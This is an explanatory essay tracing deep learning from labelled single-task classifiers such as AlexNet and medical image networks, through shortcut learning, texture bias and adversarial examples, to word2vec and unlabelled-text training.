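# From Specialised Classifiers to Large Language Models: Training Data, Generality and Understanding

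## Networks trained on labelled examples of one task, 2012 to 2018

Deep learning uses examples instead of hand-written rules to get a computer to do a task. Engineers build a neural network, a program with up to billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. From 2012 to about 2018, most of these networks were specialised classifiers, which assign inputs to a fixed set of categories for one task. Engineers trained them on labelled examples, each paired with the correct answer, usually by a person. One network could name the object in a photograph and another could sort skin lesions by disease, but neither could do the other's task.

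Developers first train large language models (LLMs), the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to predict the next piece of text across a huge and mostly unlabelled collection. The same model can then translate, write code or answer a medical question without separate training for each. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the change from earlier networks as a move from "single-task expert systems" to generalists. People still dispute whether the generalists understand anything, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how a specialist, such as an image classifier, worked.

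### One training step

An image classifier takes a photograph stored as numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs a probability for each category on a list. The network that computes these probabilities is a stack of layers made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum. In many designs, the unit first replaces a negative sum with zero. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses.

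The last layer produces one score per category. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

Training also needs a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong an answer was. For an image x with the label y, the standard loss is −log p(y|x), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

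Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each parameter, the training program uses calculus to compute a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. It then subtracts from each parameter its slope times a small number called the learning rate.

Suppose a toy network has three categories, cat, dog and fox, and is given a photograph labelled "dog". Its second-to-last layer outputs two numbers for this photograph, 2 and 1. Each category has two weights in the last layer. The weights for dog are 0.3 and 0.4, so the score for dog is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.0. The same calculation with the other categories' weights gives 2.0 for cat and 0.1 for fox. The softmax then gives dog a probability of e^1.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.1) = 2.72 / 11.21 = 0.24, while cat gets 0.66. The network favours the wrong category, and the loss is −log 0.24, or about 1.42.

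With this loss, the slope for each score is the probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. For dog, the slope is 0.24 − 1 = −0.76. The slope for a weight is the slope for its score times the number the weight multiplies, so the first dog weight has a slope of −0.76 × 2 = −1.52. At a learning rate of 0.1, that weight rises by 0.15, from 0.30 to 0.45. The other five weights change by the same rule.

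| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.10, −0.10 |
| Score before | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Probability before | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Weights after | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.08, −0.11 |
| Score after | 1.67 | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Probability after | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The loss has dropped from 1.42 to 0.96. Cat is still ahead, and changing that will take more steps. In a real network, the program also calculates the slopes for all the earlier layers, working backwards, and adjusts their weights too. It averages the slopes over a batch of images before each step. Otherwise, supervised training consists of showing the network an example, comparing its output with the label, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating.

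### ImageNet and AlexNet

Researchers had used labelled examples to train networks to read handwritten digits since about 1990. But until shortly before 2012, labelled image collections held only tens of thousands of pictures, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton noted in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and large networks needed too much computing time.

ImageNet fixed the shortage of pictures. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) designed *ImageNet* to illustrate most of the 80,000 noun concepts in WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges concepts in a hierarchy (a husky is a working dog, which is a dog). They searched for each concept's synonyms on several image search engines, in English and in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian translation. Only about one result in ten showed the right concept, so they gathered an average of more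 than 10,000 candidate images per concept and needed people to remove the wrong ones.

The ImageNet team first planned to have undergraduates sort the images. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, calculated that this would take about 19 years of non-stop work, given 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidate images for each, and three people checking every image at two images a second. The team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 49,000 workers from 167 countries sorted the images between 2007 and 2010. Each worker read the definition of a concept and marked the candidate pictures that contained it. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories required more votes. Five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat. A separate group of people checked a sample of the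 accepted pictures and found that 99.7% were correct.

From 2010 to 2017 the organisers ran an annual competition on part of this collection. The 2012 competition had 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 images for checking progress (the validation set) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers kept to themselves (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Each image carried one label, even if it showed several things, so an entry could name five categories per image. The top-5 error rate is the share of images for which none of the five matched the label.

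The 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet after its first author, had eight layers of weights and 60 million parameters. The first five layers were convolutional, which means they applied the same small grids of weights at every position in the image, so a detector for a slanted edge worked in the corner as well as in the middle. The last three layers connected every unit to every unit in the layer below, ending in a 1,000-way softmax. The network took in raw pixel values rather than the hand-designed measurements that earlier entries had relied on. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it in batches of 128 images for about 90 passes through the training set, which took five to six days on two graphics processors.

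A network of that size can overfit, which means fitting its training examples closely while doing badly on new ones. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about ten bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply some 12 million bits to determine 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting in two main ways. They trained the network on random crops and mirror images of each picture, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers at each step, so that no unit could depend on the presence of particular others.

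Their entry got a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which the team had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Five networks trained only on the competition's data got 16.4% together, and one alone got 18.2%. That single network was still eight points ahead of the runner-up, so the extra data does not explain the win.

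By 2013, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error as 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. The organisers then retired the classification track because there was little progress left to measure.

### A fixed list of answers

AlexNet has 1,000 outputs, one for each category in the competition's list, and the softmax makes their probabilities sum to 1 whatever the picture shows. The list includes the gibbon, the giant panda and 120 breeds of dog, but no giraffe, so the network divides all the probability for a photograph of a giraffe among other categories. A flat spread of probabilities might warn a user that the picture may not belong to any category, but the loss doesn't encourage the network to produce one, because no training image is labelled "none of these".

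The organisers also chose the list of categories. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, and from then on every network trained for the competition learned to tell breeds of terrier apart. No entry could report how many dogs were in a picture or whether they were asleep, because the networks had no outputs for those answers.

Adding a giraffe category requires labelled pictures of giraffes, a new output with its own 4,096 weights in the last layer, and more training. Training the network to answer a different question requires new labels for every training image and a new last layer.

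Text classifiers were built the same way, with the same softmax and loss. In sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a piece of writing is favourable or unfavourable, the input is a sentence or a review and the last layer can have as few as two outputs. A standard dataset that Andrew Maas and colleagues at Stanford released in 2011 holds 50,000 labelled film reviews from IMDb, half for training and half for testing, with labels taken from the reviewers' star ratings. The dominant networks for text at the time were recurrent, which means they processed the words in order and updated a running list of numbers after each one. A network trained this way could very often classify a review correctly, but it could not report what the reviewer disliked. Translation was another task with its own annotated dataset. Keller and Eisenmann give sentiment analysis and translation as typical of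 how people trained deep networks before LLMs.

### Reusing ImageNet features

Starting from random weights for every new task was wasteful. Many of the features AlexNet had learned for sorting images into a thousand categories clearly had other uses, which suggests that new networks were relearning them. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that responds to one identifiable property or thing. After training, AlexNet's first layer detected edges at various angles and coloured blobs, both useful for almost any picture. Its last hidden layer, just below the outputs, described each image with 4,096 numbers. When Krizhevsky and colleagues looked for the training images whose numbers were closest to those of a test image, they found dogs for a dog and elephants for an elephant, in various poses and with quite different pixels.

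In fine-tuning, a developer takes a network already trained on one dataset and trains it further on a smaller, more specific one, usually after replacing the last layer. The AlexNet team used a version of this in 2012. Their network trained on all 22,000 ImageNet categories and then fine-tuned on the competition's 1,000 had an error rate of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a network trained only on the 1,000. The fine-tuned network also had an extra layer, so the additional data may not account for all of the improvement. By 2017, according to Fei-Fei and Deng, most vision work started from a network pretrained on ImageNet's million-image subset.

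The best-known medical case is *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), in which Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues started with a Google network that already had a top-5 accuracy of 93.33% on ImageNet. They replaced its final layer and trained every layer further on their own collection of 129,450 images of skin lesions, mostly ordinary photographs, from 18 online repositories and Stanford's hospital. Dermatologists had arranged 2,032 diseases in a tree, and an algorithm grouped these into 757 training categories of manageable size. The program calculated the probability of a broader class, such as melanoma, by adding up the probabilities of the narrower categories beneath it. Training on the narrow categories in this way worked better than training on the broad classes directly.

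Features learnt from pictures of teapots and terriers therefore helped the network classify melanoma, which was a real but limited form of generality. Esteva and colleagues still needed well over 100,000 labelled medical images, about a hundred times more than most earlier skin-lesion studies had used, and they describe the method as "primarily constrained by data". The general first stage had also required more than a million hand-checked labels. The resulting network was another specialist. It could no longer name a teapot because its old final layer had been removed. For each new task, such as classifying X-rays, people would have to go back to the ImageNet version and fine-tune it again with labels for that task.

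### What "human-level" meant

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on ImageNet, slightly below a published human error of 5.1%. People called the result "superhuman" for years, so the source of the human figure matters.

The human error rate reported for ImageNet came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures for each, and asked two expert annotators to choose five categories. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at around a minute each and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that had won the ImageNet competition in 2014, got 6.8% of the same images wrong. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, nearly half of them because they never considered the right category. Both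 annotators missed the right category on only 2.4% of the 204 images they had both labelled.

The human error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so its standard error is about 0.6 points, several times the gap between it and 4.94%. The kinds of error matter more than this gap. Of the first annotator's mistakes, 37% were confusions between similar breeds or species, and 24% came from not knowing that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely failed on breeds, but about a fifth of its errors involved objects that were small or thin in the frame, such as sunglasses worn by a standing person or an ant on a flower stem. The human made no mistakes of this kind in the sample. "Human-level" thus meant a similar total from very different errors, on a test where a person's main difficulty was memorising the names of dog breeds. The 2015 paper warns that the result does not show machine vision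 to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

The dermatologists in the skin-cancer study also faced a narrow test. For each image, they chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The three sets of images paired common skin cancers with harmless growths, melanomas with moles, and melanomas with moles seen through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument). At least 21 board-certified dermatologists were tested on each set. The network's output was a probability, and Esteva and colleagues could move the cut-off to miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, or the reverse. Most individual dermatologists did worse than the network at some setting of the cut-off. Given one malignant and one benign image at random, the network gave the malignant one the higher probability more than 91% of the time.

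That result is impressive, but dermatology involves much more. Esteva and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor's diagnosis draws on context beyond the look of a single lesion, and they call for tests in a real clinic. The network also did a broader task, sorting images into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic (not a tumour). It was right 72.1% of the time, compared with about 66% for two dermatologists. The reference labels for this task came partly from other dermatologists rather than biopsies, so the team considers the comparison inconclusive.

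### Generalisation and the training distribution

All these scores measure generalisation, which is how well a trained model does on examples it was not trained on. A network could in principle get every training image right by storing the answers, so low error on 100,000 new images is much better evidence of generalisation than low error on the training set, though what it shows depends on where the new images came from.

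In theory, the training examples come from a source that produces pairs of images and labels, some kinds more often than others. The range of cases it produces, with their frequencies, is the training distribution. The aim is a low average error over everything the source might produce. Nobody can compute that average, but if the test cases come independently from the same source, the error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of it. For an error of 15.3% on 100,000 images, the standard error is about a tenth of a percentage point. Consistent with this, the AlexNet team found that their results on the validation and test sets never differed by more than 0.1 points.

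To match the test set to the training set, the organisers collected new images by the same search-and-vote procedure, then divided them at random between validation and test. This was a sensible way to run a fair competition. It also meant that both the training and test sets contained the sort of pictures that people post online and that search engines return for a noun, in roughly the same proportions. The theory's guarantee does not cover pictures from other sources.

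Out-of-distribution testing uses cases that differ systematically from the training examples, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, or scans from a hospital that supplied no training data. GoogLeNet's mistakes hinted at what such tests might find. About 13% of its errors in the 1,500-image sample were on photographs with a colour or contrast filter, and about 6% were on sketches, statues, plush toys and similar images. Few such images appeared in the test set, so they added little to the total error, but in a test made entirely of sketches they would account for all of it. The skin-lesion study had a similar gap, because the team had removed blurry and distant photographs from its test images, and patients using phones will take many of those.

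A test set from the same source as the training pictures also cannot show which regularities a network relies on. Russakovsky and colleagues looked at results for very large things such as mosques and steel arch bridges. Taking the best result from any entry, the networks named these categories correctly 96.4% of the time, but could both name the object and draw a box around it only 73.4% of the time. They concluded that the networks were probably using the distinctive backgrounds to identify the objects. If so, the networks had learnt a shortcut, a rule that works on test cases like the training examples but fails when the background changes.

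## What the specialised classifiers had learnt

The results on mosques and bridges suggested that the classifiers might be relying on backgrounds, but could not settle the question because the photographs rarely showed an object outside its usual surroundings. To find out which rule a network uses, a researcher needs pictures on which the candidate rules give different answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy example of this kind in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

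They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the team broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. It had learnt where the stars were and had ignored what they looked like. (A convolutional network, with the same detectors at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.)

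Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort all possible rules into nested groups. The widest group includes useless rules, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel. A smaller group gets the training pictures right, though some of these rules only memorise them. Fewer rules also work on new pictures from the same source. In this example there are at least three: go by position, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by shape. Only the shape rule still works when the positions and sizes change. People would call it the intended rule, but nothing in the training data shows that it is the right one.

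A short piece of mathematics shows why an ordinary test set cannot help. For any two rules f and g, the difference between their error rates is at most the share of test cases on which they disagree:

|error(f) − error(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

On the original kind of star and moon pictures, the position rule and the shape rule never disagree, so the right-hand side is zero and even a test set of a hundred million pictures would give both rules the same score. The match is less exact in real photographs. Suppose that in 99% of photographs, grass and a cow are either both present or both absent. A perfect grass detector would then score 99% as a cow detector. A larger test set from the same source would measure the one-point shortfall more precisely but would not increase it. The training loss has the same limitation because it is computed from the same kind of pictures.

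### The hospital in the X-ray

The best-documented real case comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on new patients from both institutions and from a hospital network in Indiana that had supplied no training data. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network gave the one with pneumonia the higher score 93.1% of the time at the two training hospitals, but only 81.5% of the time in Indiana.

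The two training hospitals had very different patients, with pneumonia labelled on 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If you take a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, there is about a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A rule that looks only at the hospital gets all of those pairs right. In most other pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, so the rule has to guess and gets half of them right. Zech and colleagues calculated that such a rule would score 86.1% without using the lungs. Their network did much worse when they tested it on one training hospital at a time, scoring 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH, so a good part of the 93.1% must have come from comparing X-rays from different hospitals.

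The team trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital used in training. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Most regions of a typical NIH image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital, perhaps because of differences in scanners and image processing. The pneumonia network could therefore have used this information, but the experiment did not show that it had.

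For that, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The scores are the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Score at the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 89.9 | 64.1 |
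| 9% / 1% | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| 5% / 5% | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| 1% / 9% | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 84.9 | 68.3 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the network performed on data from its training hospitals, but its performance on data from Indiana did not improve. When the disease was equally common at the training hospitals, the network performed as well on Indiana's data as on theirs.

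The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, the network had learnt something about the disease. The version trained on both hospitals' full data scored 81.5% on the Indiana X-rays, the highest of the three versions the team compared. Training on Mount Sinai alone gave 75.6%, and training on the NIH alone gave 72.5%. The shortcut mostly inflated the score on X-rays from the hospitals the network was trained on, which is the score a hospital would have seen before buying the system.

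### Cows without grass

The grass-and-cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image tagger labelled a photograph of a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". The example is an illustration based on a few photographs, though people often repeat it as if it were the study's result.

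The experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals set off by walking past. These suited the experiment because the background at each site hardly changes and no photographer chooses the shot. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal, and trained a network on ten of the sites. On images from those ten sites, taken on days not included in the training data, the network misidentified 19% of the animals. At nine new sites in the same region, the error was 41%. The mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

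Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. If the surroundings had been the only problem, cropping should have closed this gap. The gap may have remained because some background survives inside a crop, and because sites also differ in lighting and in how the animals face the camera. The result is therefore clearer evidence of poor transfer to new sites than of any one shortcut.

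### New test sets for ImageNet

ImageNet networks may also have been fitted to their particular test images, because researchers had reused the same ones for years and kept whichever designs scored best. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the photo site Flickr, pictures from a similar period and the same kind of paid workers. Every network's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its most probable category is correct, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44%.

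However, the ranking of the networks barely changed. The ImageNet results closely fitted a straight line, new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2, so each point gained on the old test brought about 1.1 points on the new one. If people had merely been fitting the old test images, the later networks should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than the earlier ones, so the progress since 2012 was real.

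Recht and colleagues suspected that the choice of pictures had lowered the scores. They built three correctly labelled versions of the new test set, which differed in how readily workers had agreed that a picture showed its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version meant to match ImageNet, 3.2 points lower on an easier version, and 2.1 points higher on the easiest.

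Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that the matching was biased. Recht's team had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of workers who accepted the label, but with as few as ten workers per picture, this estimate was noisy. The raw Flickr pictures were on average poorer examples than ImageNet's, so a new picture's high score was more likely to be due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture, the workers accepted the label 85.2% of the time for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop thus came from pictures that people also found harder, so it is weak evidence that the classifiers had learnt shortcuts.

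For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen instructions about how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 test images include 113 categories that also appear in ImageNet. On those categories, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own test.

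Clutter caused part of this loss. ImageNet pictures tend to show one object, while a bedroom photographed for ObjectNet may show several, and a network that names the wrong one is marked wrong. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew a box around the right object in 18,574 of the images and tested networks on the contents of the boxes, which recovered 10 to 15 points of the lost accuracy. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 27% to 70%. Borji also judged many of the images to be hard for people. Even so, a large gap remained. Unlike the gap in the re-collected ImageNet test, it appeared when objects were turned round or moved somewhere unusual, which rarely troubles a person.

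### Sentences that share words

Text classifiers had the same problem. In natural language inference, a network takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a test in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not imply it. Similarly, "the doctor paid the actor" does not imply "the actor paid the doctor".

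The networks tested on HANS had learnt from a standard collection of several hundred thousand labelled sentence pairs. One of them, BERT, which Google had first trained on unlabelled text, was right on about 84% of the collection's own test pairs. On HANS, the networks were nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the networks were consistently applying a rule, roughly "if the words overlap, answer yes". Far more pairs in the training collection fitted that rule than broke it, and adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data fixed much of the problem.

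Despite its earlier training on unlabelled text, BERT had relied on a similar cue in a test of reasoning about arguments. Geirhos and colleagues recount in their paper on shortcuts that the word "not" was enough to pick the right argument more often than chance, and that BERT's score dropped to chance when researchers removed such cues.

### Texture or shape

The usual account of convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on images was that early layers detect edges, later layers assemble them into parts, and the last layers recognise the shape of the whole object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with pictures that had the shape of one thing and the surface of another. They made the pictures with style transfer, which redraws one image in the visual style of a second. Their best-known picture is a cat with an elephant's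 skin. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network from 2015, gave it a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

The full test had 1,280 such pictures in 16 everyday categories. People saw each picture briefly and clicked on a category. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's and 42.9% of AlexNet's.

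A related experiment showed that a network can classify many ImageNet images with little information about shape. BagNets are networks designed so that they cannot detect features larger than a small patch of the image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of most objects, still had a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ImageNet.

To test whether the preference came from the network's design or its data, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer indicated the category. The 9-pixel BagNet scored only 10% on these pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79%, and it classified the cat-and-elephant pictures by shape 81% of the time. It also coped much better with most kinds of image noise, though it had not been trained on any of them. The same design could therefore learn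 to rely on either texture or shape, depending on its training pictures.

For several years this was the standard account of how image networks recognise objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found three faults in the test behind it. The "texture" of a picture often included colours and recognisable pieces of objects. It also covered both the background and the object, so there was more texture than shape. Finally, people answered by clicking icons that showed the categories' outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

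Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They removed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape (the outlines of parts such as an ear or a wheel) by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. The figures below are percentages of each viewer's accuracy on the intact pictures.

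| | Texture suppressed | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |

The standard network did fairly well on images without texture but very badly on images without local shape. The modern recipe, which trained the same network design for longer and altered the training pictures in more varied ways, closed much of the gap with people. But two newer networks with small or efficient designs, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy without local shape. CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, came closest to people.

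The comparison between 80 and 28 is imperfect because the two treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds hard edges between tiles that no training photograph contains. The comparison with people is more reliable, since they saw the same damaged pictures and kept 76%.

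The BagNet result also still holds. A network that can use only small patches can classify most of ImageNet, but a standard network evidently uses somewhat larger pieces when it can. The original claim was right that networks from the 2010s, given only ordinary training, relied heavily on local detail, but "texture" was probably the wrong word for that detail.

### Changes nobody can see

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google reported that they could make an image network misclassify an ordinary picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples.

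A simple way to make one, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a year later, runs the training step in reverse. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a network that classified a photograph of a panda correctly, with 58% probability. After each pixel value was changed by about one brightness step out of 256, the network classified the photograph as a gibbon, with 99% probability.

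Such small changes work because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a score were a weighted sum of these, with weights of typical size 0.01. If ε is 0.007 and every change pushes the score the same way, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. After the softmax, that multiplies the odds of the favoured category by more than 30,000. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, moving the score by around 0.03. Goodfellow's team argued that real networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the attack to work.

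### Why networks take shortcuts

One explanation for why classifiers rely on easy cues is that a label gives a picture's category but not the reason it belongs there. The loss falls whenever the network gets better at separating the categories, whatever cues it uses. Once an easy cue has brought the loss close to zero, the gradient is too small for the network to learn much that is harder. On this view, a classifier that can recognise cow pictures by the grass in them gets little further training signal to learn what a cow is.

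The other explanation is that the problem was in the training pictures. Cows were nearly always on grass, and the Mount Sinai patients were far more likely to have pneumonia. Several of the experiments support this explanation, because they changed only the data and kept the same kind of labels and loss. Training on repainted pictures produced a network that classified by shape, and equalising the pneumonia rates closed the gap with Indiana.

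However, better data can only remove a shortcut that somebody has thought of, and some shortcuts are present everywhere. Zech and colleagues mention pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. That rule might work at every hospital, so data from more hospitals would not expose it, and it would still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Here the label is the problem, because the data seldom distinguish "has a collapsed lung" from "has a tube in for a collapsed lung".

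How easily a cue is learnt also affects whether a network relies on it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where fine patterns carry the information, such as identifying fabrics or tissue under a microscope. The networks relied mostly on coarse variations in brightness, including shading and camera effects. Removing the coarsest components from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on tests from the same source. The networks had therefore relied on a cue that was worse even on the ordinary test, presumably because it was quicker to learn. Large pretrained models could show the same weakness.

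In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued against treating these odd cues as errors, based on an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, changed it imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this across the training set, choosing the wrong categories at random, so that nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, where guessing would give 10%.

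The new network can only have learnt this from the faint patterns the attack had added, since nothing else in the pictures matched the labels. The patterns must therefore also occur in real photographs and help to tell cats from dogs, although people can't see them. A network that uses them is making good use of the evidence, judged by the loss, which is the only standard applied in training. An adversarial example is a picture to which someone has added misleading patterns of this kind.

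This seems right but incomplete, and it weakens the idea that the networks were simply defective. It does not help someone who has a photograph of a panda and wants to know which animal it shows. It also fits the hospital case less well, because the link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia was predictive too, but only until the X-rays came from somewhere else.

### What a classifier knows about a cat

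In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised his colleagues not to credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution with neural networks in their paper on shortcut learning. They tell the story of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They add that networks may well be capable of more, but that a high score on a dataset is not enough to show it.

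By that rule, ResNet-50 knows a fair amount about how cats look in photographs. It can distinguish them from hundreds of other things in pictures it has never seen, using many local details at once rather than a single cue such as grass. Given an ordinary photograph of a tabby, it assigned a probability of 71% to "tabby cat" and 17% to "grey fox", a sensible second guess.

There is no sign that the network knows what those details belong to. A person shown the cat with the elephant's skin sees a cat with something odd about it, and a person shown a shuffled photograph can both name the animal and say that someone has cut up the picture. The network can only divide its probability among the 1,000 categories. Nothing in its training required it to learn that cats are alive, that they hunt mice or that a cat behind a sofa still has a tail. The category names were there for people reading the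 output, and replacing them with numbers would have left every weight in the network the same.

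## Learning from unlabelled text, 2013 to 2020

Ordinary sentences about cats often mention mice, sofas and tails, information that the label "tabby cat" doesn't contain. A network can learn from these sentences without anyone annotating them. The training program hides a word, the network predicts it from the words nearby, and the hidden word serves as the correct answer. Researchers had trained small networks this way since the early 2000s. From 2013 they used billions of words, and what the networks learned became useful for other tasks.

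### Word vectors

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two simple networks, now known as word2vec. One predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it. The other predicts the words up to ten places away on either side of a given word. The training text was about 6 billion words of news articles.

The useful product of this training was a vector for each word, rather than the predictions themselves. Each vector was a list of up to a thousand numbers that training adjusted like any other weights. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "Norway" and "Sweden", end up with similar vectors because the network must make similar predictions from them. Differences between vectors were informative too. In a famous example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding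 the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen".

On a test of 19,544 puzzles of this kind (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?), the best version gave the exact word expected 65.6% of the time. The search for an answer excluded the words in the puzzle, which made the test easier. Some wrong answers were on topic. For example, given copper and Cu, one version matched uranium with "plutonium" instead of its chemical symbol.

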